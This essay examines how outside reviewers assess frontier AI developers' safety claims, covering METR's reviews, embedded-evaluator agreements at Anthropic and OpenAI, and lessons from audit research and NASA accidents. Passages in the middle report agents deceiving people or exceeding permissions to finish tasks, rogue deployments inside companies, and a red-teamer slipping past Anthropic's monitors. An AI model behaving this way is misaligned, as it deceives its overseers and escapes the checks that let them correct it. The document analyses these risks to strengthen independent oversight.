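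But METR also had doubts about Anthropic's evidence. It thought that Anthropic's tests might miss misaligned goals if the model recognised them as tests. It also found little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities, since Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff. METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But those weeks are weak evidence about harms that develop slowly. Barrett and colleagues thought that sabotage by an AI system inside a company could take months or years to have an effect.

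Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks when told to. It later told METR privately that the experiment had faults and had probably overstated this skill. METR also handled this correction well. It became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments, whereas a reviewer who wanted to reassure people might have drawn only the first conclusion.

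### Confirming a result or testing the claim

A reviewer can check a developer's work by repeating some of its tests and reading its records, which can reveal mistakes, exaggeration or selective reporting. But a test that measures the wrong thing will usually give the same misleading result when repeated, so the reviewer also has to test the claim in ways the developer didn't choose.

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR considered whether AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment" inside a company. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that operate without human knowledge or permission.

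METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them. It measured ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and information from the companies. Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, especially when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating opponents.

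Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. Monitoring software varied in quality, but it had caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

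In one part of the study, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Repeating Anthropic's own tests, rather than using this new method, might not have revealed the weakness or why a model would struggle to exploit it.

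METR calls this study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. METR is judging its own work, but the study covered more companies and more internal activity than METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. It also didn't have to wait for a company to release a model, which makes it better suited to assessing risks from models that companies use internally.

### Four levels of assurance

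The words "independently reviewed" could describe three weeks of testing or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a review can justify.

| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, some private information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
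| 2: moderate | Months | Some internal workings of key systems, internal records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

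The assurance level describes the review, not the company, so auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At level 1, auditors would typically report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they might confirm that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its own release rules.

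In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that existing reviews had reached level 1 at best. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

The DeepMind review probably falls short of level 1, because the reviewers analysed a published argument without testing the model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have features of levels 1 and 2. The Frontier Risk Report seems closer to level 2, since it covered several systems and how companies used them.

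Higher levels of access make it harder for a company to mislead auditors. They also reduce the chance that auditors are right about one model but wrong about the company, for example because they tested only the public product and missed an internal model with wider permissions. But access alone doesn't correct a mistaken theory. If auditors could see everything at DeepMind but accepted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, they might still overlook a disaster that could happen without any stealth.

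### Agreement that proves little

A reviewer's agreement is weak evidence if the reviewer and the developer would make the same mistake. Two judgements whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.1 independent ones, according to the formula for correlated forecasts.

METR and the developers rely on models' written reasoning to see what the models are doing. METR had evidence, including its own tests of models without written reasoning, that current models need it for hard tasks. But it also relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer to a related question in 2025 had been wrong, apparently by mistake, so statements like these need checking even when a company is honest.

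Reviewers from another profession can bring different assumptions. Barrett's team included safety engineering specialists, who naturally thought of a failed software update when they read a claim about stealth. But the team also had its own habits, and marked DeepMind down for departing from the rules of the review method, which Robin Bloomfield had helped to develop.

Reviewers can also anchor on the developer's draft. Anthropic's 2025 report listed nine routes to catastrophic sabotage. Its report on Opus 4.6 listed eight and no longer included leaks that sabotage the developer. In both reviews, METR agreed that low risk on every listed route meant low risk overall. Its 2026 review didn't discuss the missing route, so readers can't learn from it whether there was a good reason to drop it.

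Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to assess the risks themselves before looking at the developer's assessment. They didn't fully manage this, since they read DeepMind's argument before listing possible routes to harm. A review could borrow the procedure some laboratories use for fingerprints. The developer would first describe only the system and its intended use. The reviewers would record the ways it might cause harm, and only then receive the safety case. They could still add to their list, but everyone could see which ideas came from the developer.

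Readers can also mistake agreement with a conclusion for approval of the argument. METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 drew partly on weeks of public use, but someone who heard only that METR agreed might think Anthropic's reasoning had persuaded it. METR's separate ratings reduce this problem. In its later review of the staff survey, METR also said what it would probably have concluded from Anthropic's evidence alone. An official deciding whether to allow a release would need this kind of verdict, since the public wouldn't have used the model yet.

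## Who chooses and pays the reviewer, and who controls publication

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its criticism of the staff survey but chose not to. Still, a reviewer has reasons to be gentle with a developer that can block a report, end the reviewer's access or pick someone else next time. Pollution inspectors and financial auditors have worked under similar terms for decades, and researchers have measured how much those terms change the inspectors' and auditors' reports.

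### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many polluting plants must have an environmental audit every year. Auditors measured each plant's pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. The plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

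Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. For two years, about half of 473 plants followed new rules, chosen by lot, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The organisers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
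3. Technical staff carried out back-checks, which meant returning to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measuring the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (smoke and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit.

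Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator's limits hadn't changed, so the plants presumably cleaned up because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

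Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without back-checks. The back-checks worked because technicians can measure a chimney's smoke more than once. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, so an AI developer could use the whole package only for the parts of a review that someone else can repeat, such as test results and searches of company records.

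### Auditors who believe what they report

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their readings were false. AI evaluators are often researchers who care deeply about safety, and it would be unfair to assume that they would knowingly mislead the public, but motivated reasoning can affect them even when they are honest.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that most bias in financial auditing is unconscious and develops through a process they called "moral seduction". An accountant gives a client the benefit of the doubt on a small matter. The next year, the client goes slightly further, and the accountant can't object without admitting that last year's decision was wrong. The accountant never has to make a clearly corrupt choice. A reviewer who accepts a rating of "very low" on thin evidence would face the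 same difficulty when rating the next, slightly more capable model.

The same paper explains why reform is slow. After a scandal, firms that benefit from a conflict of interest can call for more study and wait until public attention fades. This part of Moore and colleagues' argument is about the accounting industry's history, so it is harder to test than the psychology.

Experiments support the idea that people's judgements favour whoever they work for. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes one in which 139 professional auditors judged whether a company's accounts followed the rules in five ambiguous cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30 per cent more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though the imaginary client paid them nothing. In a later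 experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's private estimates also favoured the side they were working for, even when they could earn money by being accurate.

Threatening punishment won't do much about this kind of bias, because people who believe their own reports don't think they have anything to hide. It makes more sense to remove their reason for wanting a particular answer.

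### When disclosure makes advice worse

Companies often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects people who receive advice. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had looked at the jar more closely each suggested a figure.

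Advisers who earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about $20 when the participant didn't know this, and about $24 when the participant did. Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate than when they didn't know.

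Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, or may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted. The participants were students guessing at coins, with no professional reputation to protect. Disclosure can also work better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that people who had to disclose conflicts often chose to avoid them. Disclosure is therefore most useful before a developer and a reviewer sign a contract, when either can still change the terms.

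### The pledges of September 2026

Until 2026, most outside reviewers of AI models either tested a model through the same kind of connection customers use or read documents the developer had selected. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access to internal systems, records or staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company.

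Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters, and OpenAI said days later assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord that called for independent evaluation but didn't specify how it should work.

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's job is to attack Anthropic's models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

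Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that no organisation had deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. It said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

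Accenture's independence isn't guaranteed just because Anthropic's payments would be a small share of its revenue. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But people usually feel a conflict of interest at the level of their own team. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, the year before the energy company collapsed. That was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue, but Enron was the largest client of its Houston office. Faculty is much smaller than its parent, Accenture, and could depend on Anthropic far more heavily.

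Accenture also has a reason to want Claude to look safe, because it uses the model and helps other businesses deploy AI. Anthropic argues that this experience will make the evaluation better informed, and it probably will. But Anthropic chose Accenture, pays it and does other business with it, which combines the old Gujarat system with the sort of outside work that caused problems in accounting. Anthropic was unusually open about the arrangement's faults, but the coin experiment suggests that openness doesn't remedy them.

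### The October negotiations

In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both reportedly wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, one of these people said, Anthropic had changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide on their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether the redactions were major.

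These replies are compatible with much of what the sources claimed. A right to approve a new firm's reports is editorial control, even if Anthropic means it to be temporary. The evaluators subject to it may also be those least likely to resist. Faculty was new to this role and paid by Anthropic, whereas METR had reviewed the company several times without payment.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic published terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. The post also set a standard for independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty would probably not meet this standard if the partnership became a large part of its business.

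Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. At the highest level, they also get access similar to an employee's.

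SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, started at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This could be a sensible way to build trust, but it also means SecureBio is writing its review while Anthropic decides whether to move it to a higher level.

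Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what was removed.

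These terms are much stronger than METR's previous ones. On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they had agreed to the work before the new arrangement and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

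A veto over publication can distort the public record even if developers rarely use it. Suppose outside reviewers carry out 100 assessments and find serious problems in 30. If developers block half of the unfavourable reports, readers will see 85 reports, of which 70, or 82 per cent, are favourable, when the true figure is 70 per cent. Readers would get too rosy a picture even if every published report were accurate. They could correct for this only if they knew how many assessments had started.

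### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The main terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; conditions on using what employees say |
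| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
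| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests can detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and documents | One report; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, but METR can set its own priorities within that run. This leaves METR fairly free to look for problems the company hasn't thought of. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the scope is still narrower than METR had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

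Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Such technical help may well make models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a training run is judging its own work if it later assesses the result.

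Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR is also unpaid, so neither organisation has the problem found in Gujarat, where clients paid the reviewers' fees. But OpenAI still chose both organisations.

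OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets. A company could also use screening to exclude a persistent critic, and outsiders would probably never find out unless Transluce said so.

Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to company executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly.

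Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI hasn't released, but the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Often only a developer's own staff use its most capable model, so the public may learn nothing about the model that poses the greatest risk. The committee sits above the executives who would otherwise be judging complaints about themselves, but it is still part of the organisation under review.

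Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) strongly emphasises Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is correct or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects the company from rumours and from the mistakes of one badly informed employee. However, the condition is most restrictive where a review is most useful. An engineer might tell Apollo that a manager had ordered the team to keep repeating an alarming test until the result improved. Unless Apollo found evidence of the order in the records, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining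 to confirm it, and readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Critics said OpenAI had fallen far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

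Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee without approval who is worried about a manager's decision therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in private.

When a company chooses which employees a reviewer can talk to, it affects the findings even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose five of 100 relevant employees know about a problem. If the reviewer interviews 20 of the 100 at random, the reviewer has a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If OpenAI picks the 20 who know most about the documented safety work, and the five work in other areas, the chance is zero.

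OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what it may share, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

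The critics are right about the promise. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Anthropic's terms for METR also show that a competing developer could offer much more access. The four agreements differ because there are no standards, but that doesn't explain why none of them includes ordinary internal messages.

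OpenAI's programme could be useful even if it falls short of the company's promise. A careful study of OpenAI's largest training run could find serious problems without METR reading any Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the agreements might satisfy the White House accord, but argued that they didn't meet Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce's current six-week assessment begins in December, so its first findings can't appear before mid-January. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

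OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they were worried that the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said auditors need real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", Boise State Public Radio reported. He said Altman had overpromised in September and that the company wanted to abandon the promise quietly.

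The broadcaster's story doesn't give OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, and the employees' concern about evaluators doesn't prove they were dismissed for it. People who have just been dismissed may have both inside knowledge and a grievance. Korbak's description of the access is easier to check than the motive for his dismissal, because Transluce's published terms support it. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor something their managers would dislike.

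### The conflict over trade secrets

Developers have reason to restrict publication, because a rival could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, how much computing power it uses or which methods failed. Evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally pass these details from one to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that this risk is why Anthropic withholds the design of its models, although it generally tries to share details when the need is strong enough. The six METR employees also can't discuss their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

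The same fact can be a trade secret and evidence about risk. To find out whether training taught a model to make its written reasoning look harmless, for example, an evaluator has to see exactly what the developer rewarded. The developer may consider those details some of its most valuable secrets. If it redacts them, readers have to take the evaluator's word that the reasoning can be trusted.

A good contract sets separate rules for what evaluators may see and what they may publish. A company can let an evaluator study the rewards in full but not publish them, as long as the evaluator can report whether the evidence supports or contradicts the company's claim. Refusing access to the rewards is more damaging, because then nobody outside the company can judge the claim.

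The prospect of redactions can also affect a report. Three researchers, two of them from METR, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that the work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

METR and its partner, Redwood Research, changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had also influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

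This is the clearest public evidence that dependence on access can influence an AI evaluator. The pressure came from the developer's ability to refuse access, not from a fee. The researchers also had a public-spirited reason to be careful, because a harsher report might have made later investigations impossible. They were open about this, so readers can take it into account, though outsiders can't tell how different a bolder report would have been.

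### Which remedies would help

In a public letter, more than 200 researchers called for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The usual proposals deal with different parts of the problem, so a developer could adopt the easiest ones and leave the main weakness in place.

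Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could use it to pay evaluators. This would fit the evidence from Gujarat and Anthropic's stated preference. It would help most with commercial evaluators such as Faculty, and less with METR and Transluce, which already decline payment but still need developers to grant them access. If AI companies held most of the seats on the fund's board, the conflict of interest would move to the board.

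If evaluators are assigned at random, a developer can't choose lenient ones. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to do this, but only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and their skills differ. A lottery could assign a group that specialises in biology to examine a model's inner workings. It would also waste what an evaluator had learned about one company.

Developers could start using random selection in smaller ways now. METR could study the training run that OpenAI selected and then a second one drawn by lot. Apollo could interview employees from a random list as well as an approved one. Another evaluator could recheck a random fifth of the test results and records behind a report. If five of all the results and records were wrong, the recheck would have a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Rechecking would also discourage careless work by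 the original evaluators, which none of the 2026 agreements does much to address.

American law makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the company they audited. A similar cooling-off period would stop an AI evaluator from writing a report in the hope of a job offer, and OpenAI's new protocols cover such periods. The wait would be a greater burden in AI because so few people have the skills. Developers also want to stop evaluators from working for a competitor at the same time. That protects trade secrets but makes an evaluator more dependent on one company, so this restriction shouldn't count as a safeguard for independence.

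A report can make its redactions visible by marking where text is missing, naming the kind of information removed and explaining how much the gap weakens the conclusion. This is easy to do, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted versions of it. But readers may discount a redacted report too little, as participants in the coin experiment did with advice that came with a disclosed conflict of interest. Visible redaction works better when someone with the power to act sees the full text. Transluce's arrangement with the board committee provides for this inside OpenAI, and a regulator could do it more independently.

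**A ban on other business.** After Enron, the United States stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A similar rule would bar Accenture from assessing Anthropic while Accenture remained such a large partner. Anthropic would lose an evaluator that knows how businesses use its products, but it could still hire Accenture as a consultant and describe the work as consulting. This is the easiest of the five remedies to introduce because a developer can adopt it without waiting for a fund, a pool of evaluators or a new law.

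None of these measures would stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access after a critical report. A contract could fix the length of the work in advance and let the developer end it early only for a stated breach. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disputes. A regular schedule would also make a missing report obvious. The OpenAI pilots whose length is known last six weeks or four months, so the assessors will be writing their reports just as the company decides whether to invite them back.

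## Thresholds, commitments and internal checks

An outside report changes little if executives wait until they have read it to decide how much danger is too much. A developer can guard against this by writing a rule, while no release is at stake, that requires it to stop or add safeguards if a specified result occurs. Executives then have less room to rationalise the decision they already want. They can still get round the rule by granting an exception, denying that the result has occurred, or rewriting the rule.

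### NASA's exceptions

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, asked NASA's staff how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Their answers, which he reported in an appendix to the commission's report, ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

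Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12 per cent, so it gave little support to the managers' estimate. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The loss on the 25th flight was far more informative, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22 per cent on the engineers' estimate and 1 in 4,000 on the managers'.

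NASA could have learned more from other rockets. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which about 1 in 25 had failed. NASA officials objected that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success had to be close to 1. Carrying people was a good reason to want a safe shuttle, but it didn't show that the shuttle was safe.

NASA had a rule that might have prevented the Challenger accident. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and in July 1985 the manager of the booster project imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped further flights until engineers solved the problem. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Feynman noticed that officials had also gradually relaxed their criteria for certifying flights, often with arguments that seemed logical, so that launches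 could go ahead on time.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. One of the managers later told the commission investigating the accident that Thiokol normally had to prove that the boosters were ready, but that night it had ended up trying to prove that they would fail.

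### A safety office without independence

After the accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the head of the agency. In February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but it had done so on many flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

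The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that much of the safety staff's independence existed only on paper, because the programmes they were supposed to check funded them. The burden of proof had also shifted again, so engineers who wanted photographs of the damaged wing had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

The board recommended a technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, that would be responsible for the technical requirements and for every decision to waive them, but not for cost or schedule. NASA set up a version of this and later reorganised it, so that engineers and safety staff could take objections to senior officials outside the project's chain of command.

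The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss, but those flights don't show that the new authority worked, because the true failure rate could still have been about 13 per cent. The better argument for the authority is that it dealt with a known cause of failure. In 1985 the person who waived the constraint was also responsible for having boosters ready to fly.

### Anthropic's if-then rule

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required specific safeguards for models with specific capabilities. If a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and release until they were. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

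The policy always contained an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the old rule with some real achievements. One was making it hard to get help with biological weapons from Claude. This required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company wouldn't have managed it without a public target. The first commenter on his post estimated that someone could still get past any model's protections with about ten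 hours' effort, but said they had studied the question only briefly.

The rule worked less well when its requirements became harder to meet. The next set of thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its models from hackers working for governments, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by limiting releases so severely that the effect would be similar.

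According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's risk assessments were distorted because staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to say that its models lacked the relevant abilities, but he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. His account of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his own employer. His view of the decisions is weaker evidence, since people are poor at detecting bias in themselves.

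An invented example shows how a stricter rule could give less protection. Suppose a long pause would prevent 90 per cent of the harm from a dangerous model, but when a model crosses the threshold for a pause, assessors admit it only one time in ten. The rule prevents 9 per cent of the harm on average. A milder rule that would prevent 30 per cent, and that assessors apply eight times in ten, prevents 24 per cent. The strict rule would be better if assessors applied it in more than about 27 per cent of cases. Nobody has measured how much the prospect of a pause discourages assessors from admitting that a threshold has been crossed, so we can't use the example to decide which rule Anthropic should have had.

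### What replaced the pause pledge

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and protection against government hackers is only a recommendation. It promises regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but not as hard commitments.

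Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps two conditions under which the company would have to delay. Both concern models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
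- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it must delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The company also admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that decision would rest on its own judgement, which the old rule was supposed to restrain.

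Karnofsky mainly argues that a company acting alone would gain little by pausing, because less careful developers would carry on and the pause might not even work as a warning. He describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. He thinks a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

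He also considered keeping the pledge until Anthropic had to use the exception. He expected that nobody would be alarmed when it did, and that other developers would learn they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. It preferred an open change to a pledge that Anthropic wouldn't keep, and noted that using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

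### The objection to rewriting the rule

Critics answer that a rule fixed in advance is useful only when the company no longer wants to follow it. If Anthropic can rewrite the rule once it becomes too burdensome, it will pause only when its leaders think pausing is wise, as it would have without a rule. The change would then be an example of the failure the policy was meant to prevent.

The first commenter on Karnofsky's post considered the change a broken promise. Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and had urged the commenter to hold it to the thresholds. The commenter also reports predicting that Anthropic would weaken its requirement for security against government hackers before having to meet it, and says that employees dismissed this. The prediction was right, which suggests that an outsider could see the pressure on the rule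 more clearly than the people working under it.

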